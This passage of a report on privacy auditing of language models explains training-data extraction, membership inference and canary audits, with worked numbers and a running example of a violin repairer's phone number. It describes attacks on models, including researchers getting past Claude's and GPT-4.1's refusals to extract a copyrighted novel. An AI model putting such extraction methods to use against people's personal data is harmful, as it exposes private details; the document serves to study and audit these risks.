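Later work on fine-tuning suggests that text can be extracted after only a few repetitions. In one of Schwarzschild and colleagues' secret-code experiments, greedy queries could recover many of the codes that had appeared only four times.

Nazare, Profico and colleagues (2026) ran the largest and most recent of these tests in *Cross-Lingual Transferability of Training Data Extraction Attacks to Recover Memorized PII*. They collected 9,005 Twitter handles, 4,695 email addresses and 3,000 phone numbers from the web pages in The Pile, then gave seven models the 200 tokens that preceded each item. GPT-J completed 11.3% of the handles, 15.5% of the email addresses and 16.5% of the phone numbers. Qwen2.5 7B, a newer model of similar size, completed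 6.6%, 7.0% and 9.5%, although nobody outside its developer knows whether it was trained on these pages.

These rates are far higher than the 0.23% of phone numbers that Luo and colleagues recovered from a larger model. The two groups used different models, data and prompts, so neither result is a typical rate for language models. Nearly all the models in this research are small by current standards, and their weights are public.

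### Books from production models

Some of the clearest recent evidence on models that companies sell access to comes from books. In *Extracting books from production language models* (2026), Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues describe trying to extract whole books from four such models between August and September 2025. They gave each model the opening words of a book and, if it continued correctly, kept asking for more. They measured how much of the book appeared in the output, counting only long stretches that matched almost word for word.

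In the best run for *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*, researchers recovered 95.8% of the book from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 76.8% from Gemini 2.5 Pro, 70.3% from Grok 3 and 4.0% from GPT-4.1. Gemini and Grok complied directly. The researchers had to get past refusals from Claude and GPT-4.1, and GPT-4.1 refused to continue after the end of the first chapter. The 4.0% therefore measures only what they extracted before that refusal, and the model's weights may hold much more of the book.

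Most of their other attempts recovered 10% of a book or less. They mainly chose books that an openly available model was already known to have memorised heavily, so we can't infer from the results how much of an average book these models retain. Nor can we rank the four models, because they used different settings for each one and did not try to extract as much as possible.

The percentages don't carry over to personal data, because a famous novel has many copies and quotations across the web, while a private person's phone number usually doesn't. But the experiment does disprove any general claim that safeguards stop commercial models from reproducing memorised text. The companies were warned in September 2025, and when the researchers checked again 90 days later, the method still worked on some of the systems.

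### What an attack can miss

A model may reproduce a memorised record only after particular words. When Carlini and colleagues prompted GPT-2 with the first few digits of pi, it correctly added 25 more, but when they put "pi is" in front, it added 799. They saw the same effect with the 273 memorised texts they had found by prompting GPT-2 with snippets of web text. None came out reliably when they reused its original snippet, but nearly all did when they supplied everything that had preceded the memorised part.

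Paraphrasing can make an extraction attack miss memorised data in two ways. If the tester rewords the prompt, the model may not produce the record. When Nazare and colleagues paraphrased the text before each email address or Twitter handle, the models produced only about a quarter to a third as many correct ones as before. When they paraphrased it in another language, the number fell to about a tenth. The model may also reword the text around a detail, so that a test for matching text doesn't count it. This could have happened in the Gemma 3 test. Hayes and colleagues extend their definition to near matches, but warn that applying it can take a lot of computation, because allowing even small differences admits an enormous number of possible texts.

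Some facts about a person are spread over several records. One page may give Marta's date of birth, another her postcode, and a third may describe an unnamed patient who shares both. Lukas and colleagues cite an estimate that gender, date of birth and postcode together identify between 63% and 87% of people in the United States. A tester who checks one record at a time doesn't test such combinations. Models can also combine records falsely. GPT-2 generated a news report about a real murder that named the killer as someone who had died in an unrelated shooting. A matching program might match both fragments to training text, but it wouldn't detect that the accusation appeared in neither source.

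Extraction attacks can also miss memorised records when the tester has no copy to compare with the output. Nasr and colleagues searched Google by hand for 494 outputs from ChatGPT and found 150 on the web. Only 70 of those were in their nine-terabyte proxy for the training data, so automatic matching had missed more than half. Web searches can miss text too. Carlini and colleagues extracted text from pages whose owners had since removed it, and could confirm it only because Google still kept old copies. A tester has even less chance of recognising text from private emails or customer records, which may never have been on the web. If the model outputs a stranger's diagnosis from such a record, the tester cannot tell whether it was memorised or made up.

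Refusals and output filters can also hide memorised text. Schwarzschild and colleagues conclude more generally that a low extraction rate under one procedure is not enough evidence that the risk is low under another.

### When a guess counts as extraction

The opposite error is to count a detail as memorised when the model guessed it. Email addresses are especially easy to guess because many organisations build them from a person's name in a fixed pattern. Nakka and colleagues noticed that a widely used set of 3,333 people from the Enron data had only 404 different email domains, and that 30 domains covered almost 45% of the people. They kept only one person per domain, partly because knowing the domain makes the rest of an address almost trivial to produce.

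Asking many times makes this error more likely. Suppose again that a prompt includes the workshop's fax number, which leaves only two digits of Marta's number to guess. A model that has memorised nothing and picks them at random will be right about once in 100 tries, and over 230 samples it has a 90% chance of producing her number at least once. Each sample is ten times as likely to contain this lucky guess as it was to contain the memorised number in the earlier example, so no fixed threshold can separate memorisation from guessing. The 256 queries per person in *PII-Scope* create the same problem, because a success means only that the right address appeared somewhere among the answers.

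One remedy is to test what a model can produce without training on the record. Lukas and colleagues discarded every detail that GPT-2 could already produce before fine-tuning. This removed lucky guesses and famous names, but they note that it also hides some real leaks. If a court file concerns an Ohio man named Jim Carrey, the method discards his name because the public model could already produce the actor's name.

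Another remedy is to change the prompt. Schwarzschild and colleagues replaced the code in the model's input with a different one. If the model then gives the new code, it is copying from the prompt, and if it gives the old one, it is recalling its training data. The translated prompts used by Nazare and colleagues allow a similar rough check, because translation normally leaves names and digits unchanged. GPT-J produced 495 correct phone numbers from the original English prompts but only 16 from the Italian versions, although it wrote a phone number in more than 1,300 of its answers. Translation should have made much less difference if the model had been working the numbers out from other digits in the prompt, so most of the 495 look memorised.

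The evidence from Twitter handles is less clear. For one of the Llama models, Italian prompts yielded 91% as many correct handles as English ones. The researchers take this as evidence that what a model memorises in one language can be extracted in another. But a handle often resembles a name that appears nearby in the text, and translation leaves that name unchanged, so the model may have guessed some of the handles.

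The most reliable comparison would be with a reference model trained without the record. Lukas and colleagues effectively had one in the public model that they fine-tuned on the private data. For a commercial model, only the developer could build one, and retraining a large model to check a single phone number would cost far too much.

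## Can membership inference show whether a person's record was used in training?

An extraction attack proves that a developer trained on a record only if the model reproduces some of it. Membership inference can work even if the model reproduces none of it. The tester, who already has the record, checks whether the model behaves as if it had been trained on it. Marta Keller, the violin repairer, could try this with the orchestra's web page that lists her number. A developer could also use this method to support a claim that it left certain files out of training.

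A correct guess can itself be harmful, because a person's presence in a dataset can be sensitive. Shokri, Stronati and colleagues (2016), in *Membership Inference Attacks Against Machine Learning Models*, attacked models built with Google's and Amazon's commercial services, and one of their datasets held hospital discharge records. Anyone who learns that a patient's record was in such a dataset learns that the patient had been in hospital.

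### From a loss to a verdict

The simplest test uses the loss, the model's prediction error. Training lowers the loss on the records it uses, so the tester classifies a record as training data if its loss is below a threshold. But the loss also depends on how predictable the text is, so a single threshold mostly separates easy text from hard text. Any competent model has a low loss on a page of standard legal terms, even without training on it, but may have a high loss on a page with a rare surname and nine digits that was in its training data.

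Carlini, Chien and colleagues (2021), in *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles*, therefore judge each record against its own history. Their method, the Likelihood Ratio Attack or LiRA, works like this:

1. The tester trains many comparison models on random halves of a pool of similar data, so that half of them have trained on the record. The other half serve as reference models.
2. The tester measures the loss of every comparison model on the record and fits one bell curve to the losses of the models that trained on it and another to the losses of the reference models.
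3. The tester measures the target model's loss on the same record.
4. The tester divides the height of the first curve at that loss by the height of the second, and calls the record a member if the ratio exceeds a chosen threshold.

Suppose that models trained on Marta's page have an average loss of 2.8 on it, that reference models have an average of 3.0, and that both groups have a standard deviation of 0.1. If the target model's loss is 2.78, the ratio is about 11, so a loss like this is 11 times as likely from a model that trained on the page. (Carlini and colleagues first rescale the values so that they fit a bell curve better.)

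A version that needs less compute uses only reference models and checks whether the target model's loss on a record is unusually low compared with theirs. The tester can train these models before knowing which records to test. Other methods don't require training any models. Some compare the loss with the text's compressed size, as in the attack on GPT-2, and others use only the tokens to which the model assigned the lowest probability.

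### Why average accuracy misleads

Lowering a test's threshold catches more members but also wrongly flags more non-members. The true-positive rate is the share of records in the training data that the test correctly flags as members, and the false-positive rate is the share of other records that it wrongly flags. Researchers often summarise performance across all thresholds with the AUC, which is the probability that a random member scores higher than a random non-member. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect.

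Averages like these can hide the cases that matter most. Carlini and colleagues compare two hypothetical attacks. One identifies 0.1% of people with certainty and guesses about the rest, while the other is right 50.05% of the time about each person. Their average accuracy is the same, but only the first can expose anyone.

They found a similar problem in a real test on a model that classifies images. The simple loss attack was right 60% of the time overall, but only 48% of the time on the 1% of images with the lowest losses, where its guesses of membership should have been most reliable. It was always right about the 1% with the highest losses, none of which were members. High losses identified non-members this well because the model had fitted its training images almost perfectly. A language model that goes through its data once still predicts much of that data badly, so a high loss is weaker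 evidence that its developer didn't use a record.

Carlini and colleagues therefore recommend reporting the true-positive rate at a very low false-positive rate. At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, the loss attack found none of the image model's training records, and LiRA found 8.4%. On a small language model trained 20 times on the same Wikipedia text, LiRA found 1.4% of the training records.

### What one result is worth

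Suppose a test has a true-positive rate of 10% and a false-positive rate of 1%, and that before the test there is a 1% chance that the developer used a given record in training. Of 10,000 such records, 100 were used and 9,900 were not. The test flags 10 of the 100 and 99 of the 9,900. Only 10 of the 109 flagged records were used, so a positive result raises the probability that a record was used from 1% to about 9%. Of the 9,891 records that the test doesn't flag, 90 were used, so a negative result lowers the probability only to about 0.9%.

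The same test is worth more when use was likely to begin with:

| Probability before the test | After a positive result | After a negative result |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9% | 0.9% |
| 10% | 53% | 9% |
| 50% | 91% | 48% |

Before testing, a reasonable estimate of the chance that a record was used in training might be 50% for a public page that many sites have copied. For a private email it could be far below 1%, and then nearly all positive results would be false.

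Reducing the false-positive rate makes a positive result much stronger evidence. At a rate of 0.01%, a positive result would raise a 1% probability that a record was used in training to about 91%. The lower rate would barely strengthen a negative result, because the test would still miss nine out of ten training records. If a developer says it did not use Marta's page, a negative result therefore adds little support to that claim.

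*Membership Inference via Pairwise Likelihood Ratios* (2026) describes a newer method that improves the true-positive rate by over 25% when false positives must be rare. In the example, a quarter more true positives would raise the 9% to about 11%.

### Tests that detected dates

These calculations require known error rates, and several early estimates for language models were badly wrong. To measure error rates, researchers need records that a model trained on and records that it didn't. When the training data was secret, researchers often separated the two by date. One widely used benchmark, WikiMIA, treated Wikipedia articles from before 2017 as members and articles from after the start of 2023 as non-members. Several attacks reached an AUC of about 0.8 on tests of this kind.

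Articles from 2023 also mention different events and use different words from older ones. *CheckMIABench* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes how Das, Zhang and Tramèr exposed the problem in their 2024 work on "blind baselines". Das and colleagues trained a simple classifier that looked only at which words an article contained and never queried a language model. At a false-positive rate of 5%, it identified 94.7% of the supposed members, far more than the best attack on that benchmark. An attack could therefore score highly just by learning to tell old articles from new ones. Researchers call such a difference between the two groups a distribution shift.

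Duan, Suri and colleagues (2024), in *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?*, instead took members and non-members from the same source, The Pile. They compared text that the Pythia models had trained on with held-out text. In this comparison, attacks often did barely better than guessing. They also found that the held-out text overlapped substantially with the training text. If forty sites copied Marta's page and one copy landed in the held-out set, that copy would count as a non-member even though the model had trained on the other thirty-nine.

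Removing such overlaps afterwards can create a new difference between the training and held-out sets. Suppose there are two copies of a rare document. If both are in the training set, the researchers keep one as a member, but if one is in each set, they delete the held-out copy. The two sets then no longer contain the same mixture of text. Wang and colleagues cite a test in which a classifier that used only the words reached an AUC of up to 0.86 on data cleaned this way.

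Wang and colleagues avoided the problem by using copies of a model saved partway through training. Because the developers had shuffled the data beforehand, text from before and after the save should differ only in whether the model had trained on it. Classifiers given only the text did no better than chance, as expected. Six published attacks on Pythia models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters also did no better than chance, with AUCs from 0.487 to 0.513.

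Shi, Xiang and colleagues (2026), in *OLMo-Detect*, obtained slightly better results on newer models. They ran 18 attacks on the OLMo 2 models, which have up to 32 billion parameters and fully public training data. They matched members and non-members by vocabulary and, where possible, by date and quality. Two attacks reached the best average AUC of 0.68, including the old comparison with file compression. The best attack that needed no labelled examples averaged 0.61 on data from the main round of training.

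Success also depended heavily on the kind of text. The better attacks averaged about 0.9 on school mathematics problems but only 0.62 on people's conversations with a chatbot, and repetition did not explain the difference. The conversations are the benchmark's closest match to personal data, but their publishers had removed names and contact details, so this result is weak evidence about records like Marta's.

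When Shi and colleagues stopped matching the two groups, the AUC of individual attacks moved by as much as 0.42, in an unpredictable direction. On one collection of mathematical web pages, the mismatch raised the loss attack's AUC by 0.29 and lowered the compression attack's by 0.31. A badly chosen comparison group can therefore hide real training use or suggest use that never happened.

### Strong attacks with thousands of models

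Most of these attacks don't use comparison models, so they might have failed because they were weak. Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models* by running LiRA on a much larger scale than anyone had before. They trained more than 4,000 models, each with 10 million to 1 billion parameters, on random halves of large pools of web text, and used 128 comparison models in each main attack.

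LiRA clearly beat guessing, but not by much. Its AUC ranged from 0.547 to 0.699 on models trained for one pass through their data, as is common in large training runs. Larger models were not consistently more vulnerable, and the AUC for the model with 1 billion parameters was 0.553. More comparison models would hardly have helped, since going from 128 to 256 improved the AUC by only 0.2%. Repeated training had a much larger effect, raising the AUC for a model with 140 million parameters from 0.573 after one pass to 0.797 after ten. Membership inference should therefore work better on a model that a company has fine-tuned repeatedly on the same customer emails than on one trained only once on a web page.

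Even LiRA's most confident predictions were often wrong. Of the 1,000 records it ranked as most likely to be members, 713 were members and 287 were not. Half of the records in this experiment were members, so ranking in the top 1,000 multiplied the odds of membership by only about 2.5. If the starting probability were 1%, as in the earlier example, that evidence would raise it to about 2.4%.

Hayes and colleagues regard these results as an upper bound on what weaker attacks could achieve in this setting. The largest commercial models have far more than 1 billion parameters, and nobody has run an attack like this on any of them.

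Developers can train the comparison models with modest compute when the target model is small. *PrivacyGuard* (Melis, Grange and colleagues, 2025) describes Meta's audit toolkit, which includes LiRA. In its demonstration on an image classifier with seven comparison models, the full attack reached an AUC of 0.61, and the version that uses only reference models, which needs less compute, reached 0.53. Carlini and colleagues, who used 128 reference models for most of their datasets, had found a much smaller loss of power from the full attack to the reference-only version. A developer that reports a clean result from LiRA should therefore state how many comparison models it trained and which version it ran.

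### Testing a model through its answers

Someone who can only chat with a model usually can't see even its loss on a document. Hallinan, Jung and colleagues (2025), in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Membership Inference with Simple N-Gram Coverage*, designed an attack for this case. They give the model the first half of a document, ask it to continue 50 or 100 times, and measure how much of the real second half appears in each continuation as runs of matching words. The document's score is the best match among the continuations. Many short overlaps can raise the score, so unlike an extraction attack, this one doesn't need the model to reproduce a long passage verbatim.

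On a benchmark that separates members from non-members by date, the attack reached an AUC of 0.83 against OpenAI's GPT-4o. The researchers then built a harder benchmark from old and new versions of the same Wikipedia summaries. This removed most differences in topic, and the AUC fell to 0.55. On matched data from The Pile, where they knew what the Pythia models had trained on, the AUC was 0.53 or 0.54.

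Hallinan and colleagues interpret the low scores of newer OpenAI models as a sign of better privacy protection. That is possible, but chat training can also stop a model from continuing a text while leaving its memorisation intact, as the attack on ChatGPT showed. OpenAI's training data is secret, so the researchers had to assume that it included the old summaries.

The attack did much better on fine-tuning data, with an AUC of up to 0.86 for the Tülu models. The simple loss attack, which requires access to the model's loss, reached 0.92. Part of this success may again come from differences between members and non-members, because the non-members came from collections that Tülu's developers had considered but not selected.

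### Why an outsider cannot know the false-positive rate

Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024), in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data*, argue that better attacks will not solve the problem for outsiders. Suppose Marta wants to convince a judge that a developer trained on the orchestra's page. She has to show that her test would rarely flag the page in models trained without it. To measure that false-positive rate, someone would have to train the model again many times without the page. Marta can't do this because she has only the finished model and doesn't know what else went into it.

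A tester can run the test on other records that the model certainly did not train on, but this measures the false-positive rate for those records, which may differ from the rate for the record in question even when the records look alike. In an extreme example from Zhang and colleagues, half of all models trained without a certain record happen to have a low loss on it, while every model has a high loss on all other unseen records. A tester who tried the other records would measure a false-positive rate of zero, but the true rate for this record would be 50%.

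Finding suitable pages is also hard. Pages published after the developer stopped collecting data differ in date from the training pages, with the consequences described above. A tester can reduce this difference by comparing pages from just before the cutoff with pages from just after it, but this works only for recent pages. Official cutoff dates can also be inaccurate, and a developer may have collected some sites long before the cutoff, in which case none of the tested pages were in the training data.

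Other researchers proposed comparing a published text with its unpublished drafts, which the developer cannot have had. Zhang and colleagues object that a final version usually differs from its drafts, and that publishing a text affects other text on the web. Suppose J. K. Rowling had chosen at random between the names Harry Potter and Leo Osborne for her hero. A model that never trained on her books would still assign "Harry Potter" a far higher probability, because reviews, news stories and fan pages use the name so often.

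Personal data has the same problem. If a developer left the orchestra's page out of the training data but included a page that copied Marta's number from it, the model may assign a much higher probability to her real number than to invented ones. A test would then wrongly indicate that the developer had trained on the orchestra's page. The developer could truthfully deny using that page, even though the model had memorised her number.

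In *On the Discredibility of Membership Inference Attacks*, Rezaei and Liu (2022) found that attacks which correctly identify a training record frequently also flag similar records that were not in the training data. They describe how a developer accused in court could discredit the auditor's evidence by running the auditor's own attack on these similar records and showing the judge how often it is wrong.

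### Choosing records at random

Zhang and colleagues' objection does not apply if chance decides which record goes into the data. Suppose a publisher draws a code at random from a large set of possible codes, hides it in an article and later ranks all the codes by the model's loss. If the code had no influence on the model, every position in the ranking is equally likely for it. The probability that it lands among the k lowest losses is then at most:

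k / (number of possible codes)

If there are a million possible codes, counting only a rank among the lowest 10,000 as a positive result gives a false-positive rate of at most 1%. The test doesn't require retraining the model or knowing anything else about its training data. The code must be meaningless, so that nobody copies it, and the publisher must hide it in the page before the developer collects the page. Marta can't do this for a page that went online years ago, but *Natural Identifiers for Privacy and Data Audits in Large Language Models* (Rossi, Marek and colleagues, 2026) applies the same reasoning to random strings that were already in the data.

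A developer can randomise real records too, because it controls the training data. It could set aside 10,000 records before training, toss a coin for each to decide whether to include it, and later ask an auditor to guess which ones it used. Checking the guesses against the coin tosses would measure the attack's true-positive and false-positive rates for that model and that kind of data. The developer would have to remove duplicates from the whole pool before tossing the coins, as Wang and colleagues recommend for future model releases. The rates would still be averages over many records, so they could support a general statement about the attack but not give the exact error rate for Marta's page.

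### Testing a whole collection

Another reply to Zhang and colleagues is to test many records together, since training may affect each record's score too little to detect individually. Suppose training shifts scores by a tenth of a standard deviation. If 1,000 used records were compared with 1,000 unused ones, chance would produce an average difference that large only about 1.3% of the time.

*The Reliability Gap in Benchmark Auditing* (Zarzecki, Dubiński and Cygert, 2026) describes this method, called dataset inference. The tester needs the suspect collection and a second collection that the model has not trained on, and scores every record in both with several membership tests. The tester uses part of the data to learn how best to combine the scores, then checks on the remaining records whether the suspect collection scores higher than chance would explain. The usual threshold accepts a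 10% risk of a false alarm, which is high for an accusation.

The second collection must also come from the same source as the first, so a version of Zhang and colleagues' objection applies here too. *Unlocking Post-hoc Dataset Inference with Synthetic Data* (2025) reports a measurable difference between training posts and held-out posts even when all the posts came from one author's blog and were split at random. It proposes having a language model write the comparison texts and correcting for the remaining differences. *Blackbox Dataset Inference for LLM* (2025) adapts the general approach to models that return only text.

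Zarzecki and colleagues tested the standard method, the version with synthetic text and a third method on 25 models. Together, the methods were right in 201 of 335 tests, or 60%. With well-matched data from The Pile, the standard method was right in 28 of 32 cases. In all four errors, it failed to detect training on general web pages, the part of that test most likely to contain ordinary people's details. When the comparison data differed from the suspect data, the method sometimes wrongly treated that difference as evidence of training. The synthetic version did poorly because a few thousand documents were too few to produce realistic comparison texts.

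Dataset inference could help a newspaper, forum or hospital that owns thousands of similar records and has kept some of them private, but not someone with one web page. A positive result for a forum wouldn't prove that the developer used any particular member's posts, since the developer could have trained on only part of the forum.

### Used but not memorised

A developer can train a model on a record without leaving a detectable trace of it. In Hayes and colleagues' experiments, LiRA, a membership inference attack, did little better than chance on many of the records that a model had trained on. Retraining the model with the data in a different order could also change the result for the same record. Records from early in training tended to be harder to detect than later ones. Short records also tended to be harder to detect than long ones, so a two-line listing with a name and phone number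 may be hard to detect.

Membership and memorisation can therefore each occur without the other. A developer may have used Marta's page although the model retained nothing specific from it, and a model may have memorised her number from another site although the developer never used the orchestra's page. Even a correct finding of membership does not mean that anyone can extract the record. Hayes and colleagues could not practically extract any of the 713 members that LiRA had ranked highest.

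## What do planted canaries measure, and do they stand for real people's data?

A developer can avoid much of the uncertainty of membership inference by planting invented records, called canaries, in the training data and checking what the trained model retained. For each canary, the developer knows the exact text, the number of copies and their position in the training run. Nobody has all of that information about Marta Keller's phone number. But a model may memorise canaries differently from real people's records.

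### Planting and comparing

Suppose the developer writes a template, "The violin repairer [name] can be reached on [number]", and fills it in 2,000 times with invented names and random nine-digit numbers. The developer tosses a coin for each record to decide whether to add it to the training data, so about 1,000 are added and the rest are held back. After training, the developer measures the model's loss on all 2,000.

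This design removes most other explanations for a correct phone number. The repairer is invented, so the model can't have learned the number from another page, and the digits are random, so it can't infer them from the name. The planted and withheld records come from the same template, so they don't differ in date, topic or style, as the training and non-training texts did in many membership inference tests. If the model has clearly lower losses on the planted records, training on them is the only plausible cause.

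The developer can also plant some canaries once, others ten times and others a thousand times, to see how many times a canary must appear before the model memorises it.

### Exposure

Carlini, Liu and colleagues (2018) introduced this method for language models in *The Secret Sharer*, along with a measure called exposure. The tester lists every secret that the template could have held, sorts the list by the probability the model gives each one, and finds the canary's rank. Then:

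exposure = log₂(number of possible secrets) − log₂(rank)

With a billion possible nine-digit numbers, a canary at rank 1 has the maximum exposure, about 29.9 bits. At rank 1,000 it has about 19.9 bits, and at rank 500 million it has 1 bit, which is typical of a number that wasn't in the training data. Each extra bit halves the number of guesses an attacker needs. If Marta's number were at rank 1,000, someone with access to the model's probabilities could find it by calling at most 1,000 numbers.

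In one experiment, Carlini and colleagues added the sentence "The random number is 281265017" to five megabytes of financial news and trained a small model on it. Of the billion possible nine-digit numbers, the model gave the planted one the highest probability, about 15 times that of the runner-up, which differed by one digit. A greedy query, which picks the most probable digit at each step, would still have missed it because the most probable first digit was 0, not 2. Exposure, which is based on the planted number's rank, can therefore reveal memorisation that an extraction attack misses, but it doesn't measure how likely a user is to see the secret.

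Scoring a billion candidates is slow, so testers often score a random sample. If none of a million random alternatives scores better than the canary, the tester can be 95% confident only that the canary's exposure is above about 18 bits. Carlini and colleagues also fitted a curve to the sampled scores and extrapolated from it, which can give estimates above the true maximum. Schwarzschild and colleagues, the OpenAI team that trained models on secret codes, ranked some longer codes against 19,999 alternatives out of nearly nine trillion, so the measured exposure of those codes could not exceed 14.3 bits. Developers who report an exposure should therefore say how many candidates they scored.

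Google applied the method to Smart Compose, which suggests how to finish sentences in emails and was trained on the emails of millions of users. The researchers planted canaries made of random words between one and 10,000 times among about a billion training sequences. The rarest canaries had negligible exposure. Even with 10,000 copies, exposure reached only 10 bits, meaning the model gave the canary about 1,000 times the probability of a random alternative. This exposure was still far too low for the researchers' extraction methods to recover the canary.

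This is good evidence about random words in that model but weaker evidence about phone numbers, because a small model that read text one character at a time memorised random words less readily than random digits. Carlini and colleagues also found that stopping training early doesn't rule out memorisation. In one test, exposure peaked at about the point where the model predicted unseen text best.

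Exposure has since influenced how companies audit their own products, according to *Secrets Everywhere* (2026), which applies the idea to models that predict people's movements.

### Auditing in one training run

Some developers train with differential privacy, which limits how much any one record can influence the model, and state that limit as a number, ε. Auditors can use canaries to test whether the training respected the limit. They used to train a model hundreds of times with and without a single record, which is far too expensive for a large model. Steinke, Nasr and Jagielski (2023) showed in *Privacy Auditing with One (1) Training Run* that one run is enough if the auditor uses many canaries and decides at random, separately for each, whether to include it in the training data.

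After training, the auditor guesses that the canaries with the best scores went in and that those with the worst scores stayed out. The auditor may decline to guess about the rest. If the limit is ε (leaving aside a small allowed probability of failure), no method can guess a coin toss correctly with a probability above:

e^ε / (1 + e^ε)

An ε of 0 allows only 50%, the same as guessing blindly. An ε of 1 allows 73%, and an ε of 4, 98%. If the auditor gets 80% of the guesses right, setting the formula equal to 0.8 gives e^ε = 4, so ε must be at least ln 4, or about 1.39.

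The auditor then has to allow for luck. With 80 correct guesses out of 100, the auditor can be 95% confident only that the true success rate is above about 72%, which lowers the bound on ε to about 0.96. With 800 out of 1,000, the bound is about 1.25. Even 100 correct guesses out of 100 can't establish an ε above about 3 at 99% confidence, so 100 guesses would give much the same result for a model with an ε of 10 as for one with an ε of 50.

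An audit can disprove a claimed limit on ε but can't confirm one. If a developer claims an ε of 0.5 and the audit finds at least 0.96, either the mathematics or the software is probably wrong. If the developer claims 4 and the audit finds at least 1, the claim may be true, or the auditor may have used a weak attack or canaries that the model didn't memorise well. Even with access to the weights at every step of training, Steinke and colleagues could show only that ε was at least 1.8 for an image classifier trained with a limit of 4.

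Some leaks would escape even a perfect guesser. Keinan, Shenfeld and Ligett (2025) demonstrate this in *How Well Can Differential Privacy Be Audited in One Run?* with simple programs that have no privacy protection at all:

- A program picks one of its input records at random and publishes it. The auditor can be sure about that record's coin toss but learns nothing about the others, and one correct guess proves little because luck would produce it half the time.
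- A program occasionally publishes its entire input but usually publishes nothing. A single run will probably show nothing.
- A program takes a list of ones and zeros and reports only whether the number of ones is odd. Anyone who knows all the entries but one can work out the last, but an auditor who knows none of them learns nothing.

The last example resembles real training, where all the canaries affect the same weights and interfere with one another. The first example is a concern for anyone relying on an audit to protect individuals, because a model that memorised only a few people's numbers could pass.

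### Some canaries reveal far more than others

Developers usually plant random canaries and report little memorisation, yet outside researchers keep extracting training data from similar models. Panda, Tang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Privacy Auditing of Large Language Models* that the choice of canary explains the discrepancy. An extraction attack recovers whatever the model memorised best, but a random canary may not be easy to memorise.

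The researchers fine-tuned ten models with up to 3 billion parameters on short conversations and planted canaries, each made of ordinary text followed by a one-token secret. Each model saw each planted canary about once. As secrets, they tried random tokens, tokens rare in the training data, pairs of tokens that seldom occur together, and new tokens added to the model's vocabulary and used only in canaries. They also compared training on the secret alone, a common approach in fine-tuning, with training on every token, as in the main round. The table gives the share of planted canaries that a simple loss test detected at a false-positive rate of 1%, for a Qwen2.5 model with 0.5 billion parameters and a Llama 3.2 model with 1 billion.

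| Secret | Qwen, secret only | Qwen, every token | Llama, secret only | Llama, every token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random token | 4.2% | 0.8% | 44.2% | 1.6% |
| Rare token | 15.0% | 8.0% | 49.6% | 4.0% |
| Unlikely pair | 19.2% | 10.0% | 52.4% | 8.4% |
| New token | 49.6% | 13.2% | 28.2% | 0.8% |

In the Qwen model, new tokens raised the detection rate twelvefold when the model trained only on the secret. In the Llama model, they did worse than random tokens, so a developer can't assume that one design is the most demanding for every model. Training on every token made all the canaries much harder to detect. A clean result from the main round of training is therefore weak evidence, even with well-chosen canaries.

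The natural logarithm of the ratio of the true-positive rate to the false-positive rate gives another lower bound on ε. Random canaries would imply an ε of at least 1.4, and new tokens at least 3.9, for the Qwen model trained only on the secret, before allowing for chance. Melis and colleagues, who built Meta's audit toolkit, note that the usual way of allowing for chance assumes the canaries are independent, which they aren't when one model trains on all of them. Their toolkit also offers a calculation that accounts for this, so a developer who uses the toolkit should say which calculation they ran.

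Panda and colleagues then audited small GPT-2 models trained with a limit of 4. New tokens gave an average lower bound of 0.77 at 99% confidence, and random canaries gave 0. The conditions favoured the audit, because each canary appeared about 100 times in training and the models trained only on the secret. When each canary appeared about once, or the models trained on every token, even the new tokens gave 0.

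No customer would write a message containing a token invented for an audit. In *Advancing the State-of-the-Art in Empirical Privacy Auditing*, Mitchell, Andrew and colleagues (2026) wanted canaries that were easy to detect but looked more like real data. They had a Gemma 3 model write emails of the kind an American energy company might have sent around 2000, and they raised its temperature, which makes a model choose improbable words more often. At a temperature of 0.8 the emails read normally, but at 2 they start sensibly and then turn into gibberish.

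The team fine-tuned the 12-billion-parameter Gemma 3 model on the Enron emails, planting 3,000 canaries, usually ten copies of each, and holding back another 3,000. Membership inference worked best on the canary emails written at high temperatures, and extraction worked best on those written at temperatures between 0.8 and 1.5. These canaries gave stronger signals than the older designs, including a template in which an invented person gives their name, age, address and phone number. A developer who planted only realistic-looking contact details would therefore have underestimated what the model could memorise.

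The best temperature also depended on how many weights fine-tuning could change. With a small LoRA adapter, a 1-billion-parameter model memorised ordinary-looking emails most easily. When fine-tuning could change all the weights, the model memorised even completely random text.

Weak canaries can make a useless safeguard look effective. Mitchell and colleagues trained the smaller model with so little differential-privacy noise that the formal limit was practically meaningless. Their own canaries leaked enough to cross their threshold for concern, a true-positive rate of 75% at a false-positive rate of 25%, but none of the older designs did, so an audit using any of those would have passed the model. The researchers call low leakage in an audit "a necessary but often insufficient condition" for regarding a model as private.

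### Releasing synthetic data instead of the model

A company may keep its fine-tuned model private and publish only text that the model generated, such as artificial customer emails. Meeus, Wutschitz and colleagues (2025) showed in *The Canary's Echo* that such text can still reveal which records the model trained on, and that canaries designed for testing a model aren't the best for testing its output.

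Mitchell and colleagues developed a stronger test. They generated 100,000 emails from the fine-tuned model, trained a second model on them and checked whether it gave the planted canaries higher probabilities than the withheld ones. At a false-positive rate of 1%, this test detected 32.7% of the canaries written at a temperature of 2. An older method, which counts pairs of neighbouring tokens in the generated text, detected 1.5%. The second model could also complete some of the canaries, although it had never trained on them. A search of the generated emails for copied passages could miss this kind of leak, because a canary's influence may be spread over thousands of emails.

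### From canaries to people

Mitchell and colleagues also used real Enron emails as canaries in the same experiment, which allows a rare comparison with real records. With ten copies of each, the test on generated text detected 12.3% of the real emails, compared with 2.4% of the random canaries and 32.7% of those sampled at a temperature of 2. In this setting, random canaries would have understated the leakage of real emails about fivefold, and the high-temperature canaries would have overstated it almost threefold. But 12.3% is an average over thousands of emails, and the most unusual of them may have been as exposed as the strangest canaries.

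Carlini and colleagues recommend choosing canaries to suit the purpose of the test. Canaries that look nothing like the other training data approximate the worst case, so a developer who claims that nobody's data leaks needs this kind. Canaries that resemble the other data are better for estimating ordinary leakage.

The number of copies also affects the result. When Mitchell and colleagues planted three copies instead of ten, the detection rate for canaries generated at a temperature of 2 fell from 32.7% to 2.4%. A developer who plants each canary three times may therefore detect almost none of them, even if the model has memorised a phone number that appears on forty pages in the training data.

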